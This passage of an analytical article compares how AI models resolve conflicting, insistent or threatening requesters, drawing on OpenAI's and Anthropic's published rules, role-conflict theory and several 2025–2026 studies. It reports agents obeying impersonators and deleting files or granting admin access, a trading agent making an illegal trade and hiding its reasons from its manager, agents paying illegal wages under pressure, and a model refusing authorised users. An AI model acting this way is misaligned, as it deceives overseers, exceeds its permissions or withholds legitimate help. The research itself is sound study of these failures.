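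OpenAI has also changed how its models should treat text that comes from neither developers nor users, such as a web page or the output of another program. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* describes the first version of the Model Spec as ranking the platform first, then the developer, the user and finally tools. Under the second version, the model ignored instructions in untrusted data by default. This matters for an agent that reads email, because a stranger's message may contain both a demand and a threat. The stranger is neither a user nor a developer, and *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced the second version, describes the chain of command as prioritizing user and developer control within clear boundaries.

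The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec does not allow lower-level text to change how the model interprets a higher-level rule, even if the text claims that thousands of people will otherwise die. OpenAI also rules out self-preservation and avoiding shutdown as ends in themselves for the model. A user who threatens to have the model deleted should therefore get no more from it than one who asks politely. OpenAI updated the Model Spec again on 18 August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* mention changes on teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own abilities, but none to the chain of command.

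In BOID's terms, the chain of command is a ranking within the obligations component, and Al needed such a ranking to choose between Bob and Chris. Desires play almost no part, because the model is not supposed to have goals of its own that could compete with its instructions.

### Anthropic's three principals

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also ranks the sources of instructions, but leaves more to the model's judgement. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic names three kinds of "principals": itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in the January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution*, ask Claude to trust them roughly, but not strictly, in that order. For example, an operator may restrict what Claude does for users, but may not turn Claude against them. Claude should also refuse if Anthropic asks for something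 seriously unethical.

*Understanding Principals*, the chapter on this ranking, gives Anthropic the highest authority because it created and trains Claude. It also ties that authority to Anthropic's official decision-making processes, which are subject to outside influences such as government regulation. An employee who gave Claude orders outside those processes would presumably lack Anthropic's authority, however senior they were. Tyler found that fair procedures make people see an authority as more legitimate, whereas for Claude a proper procedure is part of what makes an instruction Anthropic's.

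Askell and colleagues compare multiple users to the members of a complex organisation. An operator can tell Claude that one user is in charge of a project's design and another of its resources, and Claude should then follow each within their own area. A school district divides authority in a similar way, with the board deciding pay and a headteacher deciding timetables. If the operator gives no such information, the ranking itself gives no reason to prefer one user to another.

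They also advise Claude to be sceptical of appeals to special authority or urgency. They do not ask it to have no interests. Claude may set boundaries with an abusive user, including by ending the exchange, and may decline to take part in something it finds wrong, as a conscientious objector would. But it should not use deceit or sabotage to stop those responsible for it from shutting it down or retraining it.

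In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany notes that Anthropic's interests generally take precedence over those of users and operators, and gives the company some credit for being open about this. He finds it less clear how Anthropic's more specific guidelines rank against each other. Because these guidelines all come from the same principal, the order of principals cannot settle a conflict between two of them.

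### Putting human control first

If a developer put human control above everything else, including finishing the task, without ranking people, its model would have to accept shutdown.

Putting human control first would settle a conflict between a person who says "stop" and a task that the model could otherwise complete. It would also deal with the most obvious threat to a model, shutdown, since a model that must accept shutdown has no reason to bargain with somebody who threatens it. But it does not settle which human should have control. If one user tells an agent to continue and another tells it to stop, both are trying to exercise control. The agent might stop, as Milgram's participants did when the two experimenters disagreed, but that would favour whoever wanted less done.

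### Are these rules legitimacy-first?

Under a legitimacy-first rule, an agent chooses between conflicting demands by who has the right to make them, and considers penalties afterwards or never. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules come close to this on penalties to the model, since neither company makes harm to the model a reason to obey someone who lacks authority.

The 16 cases of the 1958 theory allow a more exact comparison between the moral superintendent and a model that follows the second version of OpenAI's ranking. Suppose the board and the teachers make incompatible demands of the model, and neither demand breaks a hard rule. A demand is legitimate here if a user types it, and illegitimate if it appears in a document the model is reading. If only one demand is legitimate, the model meets it (cases 5 to 12), and if neither is, it ignores both (cases 13 to 16). The moral superintendent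 does the same in all 12 cases.

The superintendent and the model differ in cases 1 to 4, where both demands are legitimate. The superintendent compromises, while the model follows the later demand. But if the board's demand is in the developer's instructions and the teachers' demand is in a user's message, the model follows the board regardless of order. Penalties do not change the model's response in any of the 16 cases, even to break ties.

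Gross and his colleagues treated legitimacy as the superintendent's own judgement. OpenAI, by contrast, has already decided what authority each level in its chain of command has, and the model only has to apply that decision. This is closer to Parsons's view that institutions establish legitimacy. Anthropic leaves more room for the model's judgement, since Claude is supposed to consider whether an instruction is ethical as well as where it came from.

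The rankings also attach authority to channels more than to people. A superintendent's standing instructions for a school's assistant have the developer's authority, but a question the same superintendent types the next day has only a user's. Anthropic likewise classifies someone as an operator or a user by their role in the conversation. This is practical because a model can identify a message's channel much more easily than its sender. But an intruder who edits the standing instructions gains the developer's authority without any right to it, and a board chair who types as a user may have less authority over the model than the contractor who set it up.

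Legitimacy and sanctions are hard to separate for artificial agents too, because the order of authority over a model is roughly the order of power over it. The company that trains a model has the highest authority and can also retrain it or shut it down. A developer can rewrite its instructions or replace it with another model, while a user can usually do little more than complain or leave. A school board similarly has both the right to direct its superintendent and the means to dismiss one. If a model sides with the developer against a user, it may be following the ranking, or its training may have taught it to favour whoever can do most to it. The two explanations predict different behaviour only when someone low in the ranking can make a serious threat.

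## 2025 and 2026: what AI models do when requesters conflict, insist or threaten

OpenAI and Anthropic rank the people who may instruct their models, and neither company treats a threat to the model as a reason for it to obey. Models might not follow these rules, and since 2025 researchers have tested them with requesters who disagree with each other, keep asking or make threats.

In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) described the agent's problem mathematically, then gave 26 models conflicting instructions from simulated colleagues of different rank.

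### The agent's problem as a formula

One agent serves *n* users. Each user has an authority level, some private information and a utility function *U*, which measures how well an action *a* serves that user. The agent should choose the action that maximises

*w*₁*U*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*a*)

Someone other than the agent sets each weight *w*, which represents how much a user counts. Two hard rules exclude some actions before the agent adds anything up. The precedence rule forbids satisfying a lower-ranking user at the expense of a higher-ranking one who wants something incompatible. The access rule forbids revealing private information to anyone the policy does not authorise.

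Suppose a school district's agent is drafting the report on teachers' pay. The board chair, who has authority level 9, wants the report to recommend 3 per cent, and three teachers, each with level 4, want 8 per cent. Let the weights equal the authority levels, and let each person's utility be 1 if the report recommends their figure and 0 if it does not. Recommending 3 per cent then scores 9, and recommending 8 per cent scores 12. But the precedence rule excludes the teachers' figure, so the agent recommends 3 per cent, however many teachers want 8.

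Unlike legitimacy in the 1958 theory, authority in this formula has degrees, so the agent follows the higher-ranking person where the moral superintendent would compromise. The formula also leaves out sanctions. Each *U* measures what happens to a user, not what the user might do to the agent, so a teacher's threat to have the agent replaced does not change the result. The formula would describe an expedient agent only if it subtracted the penalty the agent expects for each action.

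### When users of different rank disagree

Yang and colleagues gave their simulated office workers authority levels from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for a chief executive. In one test of 304 scenarios, the model reads instructions from up to ten users and lists the ones it will accept. For example, a chief executive may want to halt development of a new product while an engineer wants to continue it and post updates on a personal blog.

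A model's score on this test, called F1, falls if it accepts wrong instructions or leaves out right ones. If a model should accept five instructions and it accepts four, three of them correctly, its score is 2 × 3 / (4 + 5), or 67 per cent. In a second test, with 1,298 scenarios, the model has to carry out the instructions, and a program checks whether it did, for example whether a report stays under 100 words. The model is instructed in the prompt to put the higher authority first in any conflict.

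In a third test, the model controls access to confidential information, such as a salary database, and has a list of people who may see it. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

| Model | Choosing instructions (F1) | Carrying them out | Withholding secrets from unauthorised users | Serving authorised users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
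| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.1 | 87.4 | 84.7 | 90.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 |

The best models apply a ranking almost perfectly when the prompt states it. A model can score low because it refuses too many people, not only because it sides with junior users. This was much of GPT-5.2's problem, since it accepted fewer than half of the instructions it should have accepted.

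High scores are also hard to interpret, because the correct answer depends on both rank and what serves the company. The engineer in the example is junior, but posting company work on a personal blog is also improper, so a model could refuse for either reason.

Most models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GLM-5.3 fell from 94.2 to 91.2 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol from 94.2 to 86.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from about 86 to 62. To test whether junior users had distracted the models from their seniors, Yang and colleagues took 368 of the conflicts and gave four models the request of one top-ranking user at a time, with everybody else removed. If distraction was the problem, the scores should have recovered. Qwen3-30B gained 11 points and GPT-4o-mini gained 6, but GPT-5.2 hardly changed and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 7. These two stronger models may have scored lower in the conflict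 scenarios simply because the tasks were harder.

In a fourth test, nobody outranked anybody else, and the model had to find a meeting time that suited every required participant. Van de Vliert thought people look for this kind of solution when two demands are equal. GLM-5.3 did best, succeeding 80 per cent of the time. When Yang and colleagues kept the same calendars but had one organiser speak for the whole group, success rose by 15 to 32 points in all four models they tried. Models evidently have trouble keeping track of who wants what, even when they don't have to decide whom to obey.

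### Users who keep asking

The gatekeeper test also showed that some models withhold secrets less reliably when people keep insisting. In conversations of up to ten rounds, Claude Sonnet 5's score for withholding secrets fell from 99.7 per cent in the first round to 91.1 in the last, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 98.6 to 77.8. GPT-5.2 revealed no secrets in any round.

GPT-5.2 had a perfect record, but it failed to serve authorised users about 40 per cent of the time. When Yang and colleagues tested it with only one authorised user, it served that user almost every time. With only one unauthorised user, it leaked secrets in 32 per cent of conversations. Having both kinds of user present seems to have made it more cautious with everyone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite, leaking more when both were present than when the unauthorised user was alone.

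So a model's response to one person's demand depends on who else is in the conversation, even if the other people don't affect whether the demand is legitimate. The 1958 theory doesn't allow for this.

### Formal rank and social standing

Yang and colleagues stated each user's rank in the prompt. In many products, the only sign of an instruction's rank is whether it appears in the "system message", which holds the developer's standing instructions, or in the user's messages. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models respect this difference. They put one instruction in the system message, such as to answer only in English, and a conflicting one in the user's message, such as to answer only in French. They created 1,200 conflicts by combining 100 writing tasks with six pairs of instructions, using each pair in both arrangements.

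The models followed a single instruction 75 to 91 per cent of the time. When instructions conflicted, they obeyed the system message less often, with averages ranging from 9.6 per cent of cases (Qwen2.5 7B) to 45.8 per cent (GPT-4o-mini). GPT-4o averaged 40.8 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29.9 per cent. All these models date from 2024.

In the 2026 version of their paper, Geng, Li and colleagues also put both instructions in a single user message and varied the source given for each. The two sources might be a chief executive and an intern, an article in *Nature* and a blog, or a majority and a minority. The table shows how often three models followed the higher-status instruction, counting only answers that followed exactly one of the two.

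| Model | System message over user | Chief executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that social hierarchies influence models more than formal roles do, but their results only partly support this. Because they swapped the labels and the order of the instructions, a model that ignored the labels should score about 50 per cent. Qwen scored 54 per cent for the chief executive, barely above that. Claude scored 32.4 per cent, which at face value means that it followed the intern more often.

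The figures in the first column are low because the models mostly obeyed the user, whose message also contained the task. This disadvantage did not apply to the social labels. Only the majority label raised all three models clearly above 50 per cent. One of the majorities was "90% of surveyed experts", so expertise may have contributed.

Models respond more reliably when told whom to follow. When Geng and colleagues labelled the two instructions and stated which had priority, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's obedience rose from 20 to about 77 per cent. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Telling a model that its partner had a doctorate and 18 years of experience made little difference (an asymmetry of 6 per cent, not statistically significant). Telling it that it was the junior trainee and should give the senior expert's judgement significant weight had a much larger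 effect. The second message is practically an order to defer, so the result is better evidence that models follow instructions about authority than that they recognise authority themselves.

Job titles can still influence a model even when the ranking is stated. Yang and colleagues gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title, usually an intern or a junior employee, and explained that authority followed ownership of the task. Three of the four models they tested did as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.7 points, so it seems to have relied partly on the titles. This matters if a district puts a junior clerk in charge of its budget and gives the clerk and the superintendent the same agent.

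Training can strengthen the effect of formal rank. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2026) reports a gain of about 20 percentage points in conflicts from training models to reason about which instruction has priority. Agents may also need more ranks than developers and users provide. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, built 853 tasks with up to 12 levels of authority. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) examines whether the outcomes of two-way conflicts predict what happens when three or five sources compete, a question that Kuokkanen's generalisation also raises. Its scenarios separate an instruction's place in the conversation from its label and its stated priority, which Geng and colleagues could not fully do.

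### Prestige without a right to ask

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash in 126,000 conversations with requests that the models ought to refuse, comparing each persuasive prompt with a matching version without the persuasion. Compliance rose from 25 to 35 per cent when the request came from Marie Curie instead of a stranger standing near her. Being a respected expert with a Nobel prize does not entitle anyone to an exception, so something other than legitimacy raised compliance.

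A request from the model's "sister" raised compliance even more, from 23 to 45 per cent. The situation resembles that of Stouffer's proctor and the cheating room-mate. The researchers warn against ranking the two appeals, because the effects depend heavily on the wording.

Some models can suppress this deference when told to. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), GPT models showed little bias towards authority once the prompt asked for none, while Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B changed by only 1 or 2 per cent. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) examines three small models that abandon correct answers under the influence of authority figures. Their internal representation of the speaker's authority was almost independent of their representation of the correct answer. A model may therefore defer to a doctor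 without changing its internal representation of the correct answer, which is one reason to measure models' behaviour as well as their apparent knowledge.

### Agents among people who do not own them

These experiments used short, artificial exchanges. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) instead ran six agents for two weeks with email accounts, stored files and a shared chat server. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner who set it up and controlled it. Twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

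The agents obeyed many people who had no authority over them. The two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, listed, created and transferred files for a researcher who was not their owner, even when the requests did not benefit the owner. An agent called Ash gave another non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, after he said that time was running out. It then gave him the text of nine of them.

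However, the agents were inconsistent. When a researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied, although both ran on the same model for the same owner. Mira adopted Doug's more cautious policy after the two discussed their responses.

In another case, a researcher changed his display name to that of Ash's owner. In the original channel, Ash checked his permanent user number and refused him. In a new private channel, Ash did not check, and it followed his orders to delete its own files and hand over administrative access. The 1958 definition counts this as obedience to a legitimate demand, because legitimacy depends on what the incumbent believes. A legitimacy-first rule therefore can't protect anyone, including the owner, unless the agent can reliably identify people.

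The clearest case of pressure began with a real wrong. Ash had published the names of six researchers without asking them. One of them complained, rejected each remedy as inadequate and demanded more:

- Ash deleted the names from its stored memory.
- It showed what it had removed, but refused to reveal the whole memory file.
- It offered to delete the file, then refused.
- It agreed to leave the server and stopped helping other people.

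Ash kept making concessions even as the researcher's demands became less legitimate. The researcher had a good claim to the first remedy but hardly any to the last, and the only penalty for refusing was more reproach. When the owner told Ash that the server was Ash's own and that it could remove people, Ash immediately agreed to stay. The owner's authority outweighed an hour of complaints, but only after the owner noticed what was happening.

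Shapira and colleagues conclude that agents tend to satisfy "whoever is speaking most urgently, recently, or coercively". This summarizes the agents' failures reasonably well, but the researchers were looking for failures and did not measure how common they were. The agents also resisted some strong pressure. One rejected more than 14 attempts to claim authority with fake system commands. Two agents, Doug and Mira, refused an urgent email from someone who claimed to be their real owner and to have lost his accounts to an impostor, but they checked his claim only by asking the account that might have been stolen.

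### Threats and tips

In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tried stronger sanctions than reproach and urgency. Their prompts included threats to punch the model or report it to human resources, and offers of tips of a thousand or a trillion dollars. One prompt contained an email saying that the model would be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials. They tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini on 198 doctoral-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, asking each question 25 times with each prompt.

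Neither threats nor tips had a meaningful overall effect on accuracy. Of 80 comparisons with the plain question (eight prompts, five models and two sets of questions), 15 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about four at the usual 5 per cent level, so the prompts did have some effects, but some raised accuracy and others lowered it. The email about replacement made both Gemini models do worse on the engineering questions, because they sometimes discussed the email instead of answering. A story about a mother's cancer treatment, which also promised a billion dollars, raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on the same questions by nearly 10 points.

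This is good evidence against threatening a model to get better answers, but it is little evidence about role conflict, because everybody in the experiment wanted a correct answer. A superintendent who fears dismissal may recommend the board's figure even if the fear doesn't improve their arithmetic. To test for this effect in a model, a researcher would have to threaten it for choosing one person's demand over another's.

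### Targets that only a violation can meet

Workplace experiments come closer to a conflict between role demands, because they set pressure to perform against a rule. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, in which GPT-4 worked as a trading agent. Under pressure from its manager to perform, it made an illegal insider trade and hid its reasons from the manager. The 2026 study covers company purchasing, where buying from a certified supplier may cost more, and documents agents that break the rule on certified suppliers to save money.

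*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) isolates the effect of pressure more carefully. In one simulation, the agent pays wages under a cost target that tightens every ten periods, ending at 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320. Five models, including Qwen3-Max and o3-mini, paid the illegal wage, while three kept to the legal minimum. No model broke the law in an otherwise identical simulation without the tightening target. In a trading simulation, violations also occurred only after the target became impossible to meet legally.

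The comparison shows that the target caused the violations, but not why the models followed it. An employer's target is also an instruction from someone with authority, so the five models may have put the employer's right to set targets above the law, regardless of what would happen if they missed one. The same difficulty arises with superintendents and their boards.

*Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) varies both the source of the pressure and the stakes. Its agents review a company's accounts and produce an estimate, which other people then challenge. No model yielded significantly to the client, who wanted a lower estimate. Some models yielded to people inside the audit firm, but moved towards a more conservative figure. When the researchers added a career inducement, most models referred the matter to someone else instead of yielding.

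Legitimacy seems to explain this, since an auditor's colleagues have a better claim to influence the estimate than the client does. However, a lower estimate may also conflict with professional standards while a conservative one does not, so the models may have been judging the request rather than the person making it. Referring the matter upwards would count as avoidance in the 1958 theory, which mostly predicts avoidance when neither side has a right to its demand. But for an auditor under pressure, it may simply be the proper procedure. The pressure and the inducement were mild, so stronger ones might have a different effect.

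### Rights and penalties have not been varied independently

A test of the 1958 theory needs to independently vary each requester's right to ask and power to punish the model. None of these experiments does this with two competing requesters.

| Study | Does the right to ask vary? | Does a penalty or reward for the model vary? | What competes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Yes, by rank or permission | No | Several users' demands |
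| Geng and colleagues | Yes, by position and label | No | Two instructions |
| Meincke and colleagues, 2026 | No, only prestige and similar appeals | No | One request and the model's own limits |
| Shapira and colleagues | Yes, but without controls | Reproach only, without controls | Owners' and other people's demands |
| Meincke and colleagues, 2025 | No | Yes | Nothing |
| *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* | No | Pressure from targets | A target and the law |
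| *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* | Partly, inside or outside the firm | A mild career inducement | A challenge and the agent's own estimate |

The audit study comes closest to showing what a model does when one person has the right to decide and another can punish it, but its findings do not show this. Yang and colleagues' gatekeeper test is also fairly close, since it includes people with and without permission and compares ordinary requests with urgent ones. Urgency made little difference to how well the models kept secrets, but nobody threatened the models. Research on agents with several requesters has often focused on privacy. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), for instance, tests whether an agent protects its principal's private information from the person it is negotiating with. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*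 (2026), a review of assistants that deal with more than one person, still lists conflicts between principals as future work.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. A model drafts the pay report for a board chair who wants a 3 per cent raise and a teachers' leader who wants 8 per cent, and the prompt states that only the chair may decide. In the first version, nobody makes a threat (case 8 of the 1958 theory). In the second, the teachers' leader can have the model replaced and threatens to do so if the report recommends 3 per cent (case 6). If the model recommends the 8 per cent raise more often in the second version, the threat has had an effect.

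A threat also shows how strongly somebody feels, so a third version should have the teachers' leader describe the matter as urgent without making a threat. The researcher should repeat all three versions with the right to decide given to the other figure, in case the model simply favours one of the two. All six models in *Control Illusion*, for example, preferred lower-case text to capitals, whoever asked for it. It would also help to ask the model what it expects to happen if it refuses, because it may not believe the threat.

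If a threat doubled the share of reports recommending 8 per cent, from 5 to 10 per cent, a researcher would have a good chance of detecting the effect with about 430 runs of each version. This is feasible, since Meincke and colleagues ran each of their threats 4,950 times per model on the science questions alone. The runs would have to cover many different disputes, because a model might respond to a threat over teachers' pay but not to one over the school timetable.

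## The two rules compared on one shared AI agent

An experiment with threats would show how a model responds to them, but a designer also has to decide how it should respond. In an invented example, a company uses one AI agent to pay its suppliers. An events firm sends an invoice for £40,000 and asks for payment to a new bank account. The finance head tells the agent to hold the payment until someone confirms the account by phone. The sales head tells it to pay today, because the events firm is running a customer conference next week, and threatens to have the agent replaced if it doesn't.

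Under company policy, the finance head decides when payments go out. The finance head would not penalise the agent for paying early, but the sales head could get it replaced. This is case 6 of the 1958 theory, in which one person has the right to make their demand and the other can impose a strong penalty.

### Hold, pay or pay half

A legitimacy-first agent holds the payment and a sanction-first agent makes it. Like the moral-expedient superintendent, an agent that gives equal weight to rights and strong penalties would compromise, perhaps by paying £20,000 today. This is a bad result because, if the new account belongs to a fraudster, the company loses £20,000 and still owes the events firm the full £40,000.

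A weighted balance can also use degrees. Suppose the finance head's right has a weight of 6 and replacement a weight of 10, and the agent multiplies the 10 by its estimate of the chance that the sales head will carry out the threat. It holds the payment if its estimate is below 60 per cent and pays if it is higher. The sales head can get the money released just by sounding more determined, although nothing about the invoice has changed. Raising the weight of the right to 11 would outweigh this threat but not a worse one. If the right outweighs every possible threat, the agent is no longer balancing and has become a legitimacy-first agent.

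Now suppose that both heads have a right to decide. The £40,000 is a refund to a customer, and under company policy the finance head controls the timing of payments while the sales head controls refunds. The sanction-first agent still pays. The weighing agent also pays, because the sales head now has a right to decide as well as a threat. The legitimacy-first agent needs a further rule to break the tie. If penalties break ties, it pays. If it refers ties to the chief executive, it can hold the money while it waits, because it can still pay tomorrow but may never recover a payment to the wrong account. It could also look for what van de Vliert called a solution, such as asking the finance head to approve a payment today into the customer's old account.

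In a third version, neither head has a right to decide, because the company is disputing the invoice and its lawyers control the payment. The other two agents still pay because of the threat, while the legitimacy-first agent ignores both heads. But the money must either go out today or stay where it is, so ignoring both heads has the same result as obeying one of them. The agent's default therefore matters as much here as how it ranks people. If its standing instructions are to pay every invoice on its due date, and this one is due today, the sales head gets the payment anyway.

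Finally, the sales head drops the threat, changes the display name on a chat account to the finance head's, and writes that the bank account is genuine and the agent should pay. An agent that believes the message pays under any of the three rules, because the finance head appears to have lifted the hold.

| Version | Legitimacy-first | Sanction-first | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only finance has the right, sales threatens | Hold | Pay | Pay half |
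| Both have the right, sales threatens | Tie | Pay | Pay |
| Neither has the right, sales threatens | Follow the default | Pay | Pay |
| Sales poses as finance, nobody threatens | Pay if deceived | Pay if deceived | Pay if deceived |

Forgery is a more serious problem for the legitimacy-first agent than for the others, because people without a legitimate claim can influence it only by faking one. Shapira and colleagues' agent Ash obeyed a stranger who had only copied its owner's name. Threats can also be false. A sales head may falsely claim a say over the company's software, so a sanction-first agent has to check people's power, just as a legitimacy-first agent has to check their identity.

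Checking identity is usually worth the delay. If a day's delay costs the company £800 and a payment to a fraudster costs £40,000, paying without a check makes sense only if the chance of fraud is below about 2 per cent.

### Whether it pays to threaten

The example so far has taken the sales head's threat as given, but staff who know how the agent decides can work out whether a threat is worth making. Suppose winning the dispute is worth 5 to each head, a head who makes a threat loses 1 in effort and goodwill, and the heads split the 5 if their claims are equal. Only the finance head has the right to decide, and the sanction-first agent never considers rights. The table lists the finance head's result first and the sales head's second.

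| Who threatens | Sanction-first | Legitimacy-first | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.5, 2.5 | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
| Sales only | 0, 4 | 5, −1 | 2.5, 1.5 |
| Finance only | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Both | 1.5, 1.5 | 4, −1 | 4, −1 |

With a sanction-first agent, each head does better by threatening, whatever the other does. A head who threatens alone gets 4 instead of 2.5, and one who answers a threat with a threat gets 1.5 instead of nothing. Both therefore threaten and get 1.5 each instead of the 2.5 each would get if neither threatened, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Having the agent fall back on rights when nobody threatens does not help. The sales head would then get nothing by keeping quiet, so would still threaten, and the finance head would have to do the same.

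With a legitimacy-first agent, a threat only costs its maker 1, so neither head makes one.

The weighing agent gives the oddest result, because the finance head, who is in the right, has to threaten more often than the sales head. If the finance head keeps quiet, the sales head gains by threatening. If the sales head threatens, the finance head gains by threatening back, which makes the sales head's threat worthless. But once the sales head stops, the finance head has no reason to continue. The only stable arrangement is for each to threaten some of the time. With these numbers, the finance head threatens in 60 per cent of disputes and the sales head in 40 per cent.

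A legitimacy-first agent that uses penalties to break ties brings back some of the threats. Both heads will threaten when they can tell that their rights are equal. When they can't tell, threats are still worthwhile if more than 40 per cent of disputes are ties, because a head gives up 1 to make any threat and gains 2.5 from it in a tie. This is a good reason to refer ties to a person and never consult penalties.

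The argument assumes that people lose little by making threats. With a sanction-first agent, threatening stops being worthwhile once the loss from it exceeds 2.5, half the value of winning, and a company could increase that loss by reporting every threat to the chief executive. Repeated disputes can also discourage threats. If each head would answer a single threat by threatening in every later dispute, both can do better by making no threats, provided the chance of another dispute after each one is at least 60 per cent. So a sanction-first agent might do little harm in a small, stable team, but it would do more among strangers, who have less reason to restrain themselves.

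### Making threats useless

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, distinguished two things that people call threats. Someone who says "I will fight if you attack me" may only be describing what they would want to do anyway. Someone who threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour would have no incentive to carry it out, and hopes never to have to.

The sales head could give the agent information or make a threat. "If payments keep taking a week, my team will need another system" is information about the agent's usefulness, and the company should hear it. A threat to replace a working agent over one held invoice is useful to the sales head mainly if the agent gives in, because carrying it out would cost the sales department time and money.

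People can protect themselves from the second kind by being unable to give in. Schelling's examples include the time lock on a bank vault, lorries with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm, and universities where a lecturer cannot change a grade after recording it. A person who seems unable to understand a threat, or too obstinate to heed it, may also deter threats. A designer can build this protection into an agent. If only the finance head's approval in the payment system can release the £40,000, threatening the agent in a chat window is pointless.

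The protection works only if people know about it beforehand. Schelling points out that both sides lose if obstinacy fails to deter someone from committing to a threat. A sales head who learns that the agent ignores threats only after making one may have it replaced to save face, and the company then loses an agent that was doing its job properly. The company should therefore announce the rule before any dispute.

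Schelling also noticed that an extortionate threat often works only when someone can attach it to ordinary business. Negotiators authorized to discuss only tariffs on cheese and cars are harder to threaten with a tariff on some other product. The company could likewise separate decisions about which agent to buy from arguments over particular payments, for instance by reviewing the agent once a year on evidence from every department.

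### A gunman's order

This case for the legitimacy-first rule would be weaker if a right to command were just a reliable power to punish. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961) argued that the two differ. In his example, a gunman orders a man to hand over his money and threatens to shoot him if he refuses. If the man obeys, we would say that he was obliged to hand over the money, but not that he had an obligation to.

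Saying that the man was obliged mainly describes his beliefs and motives. He expected serious harm and acted to avoid it. A threat to pinch him would not have been enough. Having an obligation does not depend on fear. A man with a duty to report for military service still has that duty after he has bribed the police and the court and has nothing to fear.

The sales head is in roughly the gunman's position. The agent is at most obliged to pay, and only if replacement matters to it. The finance head's order is binding under the company's rules, even though nothing would happen to the agent if it disobeyed.

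The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin defined an obligation by the chance of suffering for disobedience. Hart's main objection was that breaking a rule justifies a hostile reaction as well as making one likely. The sales head may be just as angry if the agent holds the money as the finance head would be if it paid early, but only the finance head would have grounds for complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* adds that, under the law, murdering and going to prison is not an acceptable alternative to not murdering. López y López's "pressured" agent treats a fine as an acceptable alternative to obeying, so it skips the three quotes whenever the fine would hurt it less than the delay.

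In Hart's account, people speak of obligations when the general demand for conformity is insistent and those who deviate face serious pressure. The rules in general therefore need pressure behind them, though each order does not. If everyone in the company had ignored the finance head's holds for years without consequences, the written policy would be poor evidence of who decides.

Hart's account has a weakness that matters for an agent that learns by observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that bystanders might regularly urge victims to give a mugger their wallets, which could satisfy Hart's conditions without creating any obligation. An agent that worked out who was in charge by watching whom the staff obey could similarly mistake fear of a sales head for recognition of that person's authority. The sanction theory has not been entirely abandoned either, since a later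 version of the encyclopedia entry cites Schauer's 2015 reformulation of it.

### Orders that replace other reasons

An agent could still weigh a right against a power to punish, even if the two differ, but Joseph Raz gave a reason not to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), he held that a legitimate order gives people a reason to do what it requires and a second reason not to act on some of the considerations against it. The order replaces these considerations, so it does not have to outweigh them.

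In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another person's. He answers that someone normally has authority over people who would better follow the reasons that already apply to them if they obeyed that person's orders instead of judging for themselves.

Suppose the agent's own judgement about whether to hold a payment is right 80 times in 100, while the finance head, who knows about recent frauds, is right 95 times. If the agent always follows the finance head, it is also right 95 times. If it follows only the orders it agrees with, it is still acting on its own judgement and is right 80 times. It therefore benefits from the finance head's knowledge only if it also follows orders that look wrong to it.

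This seems irrational to critics such as Heidi Hurd because it means ignoring the facts of the case. Raz replied that people should override an order when it is clearly mistaken and otherwise follow it without reconsidering the question. If the finance head's hold names the wrong supplier, the agent can query it without reconsidering whether checks on bank accounts are worth the delay.

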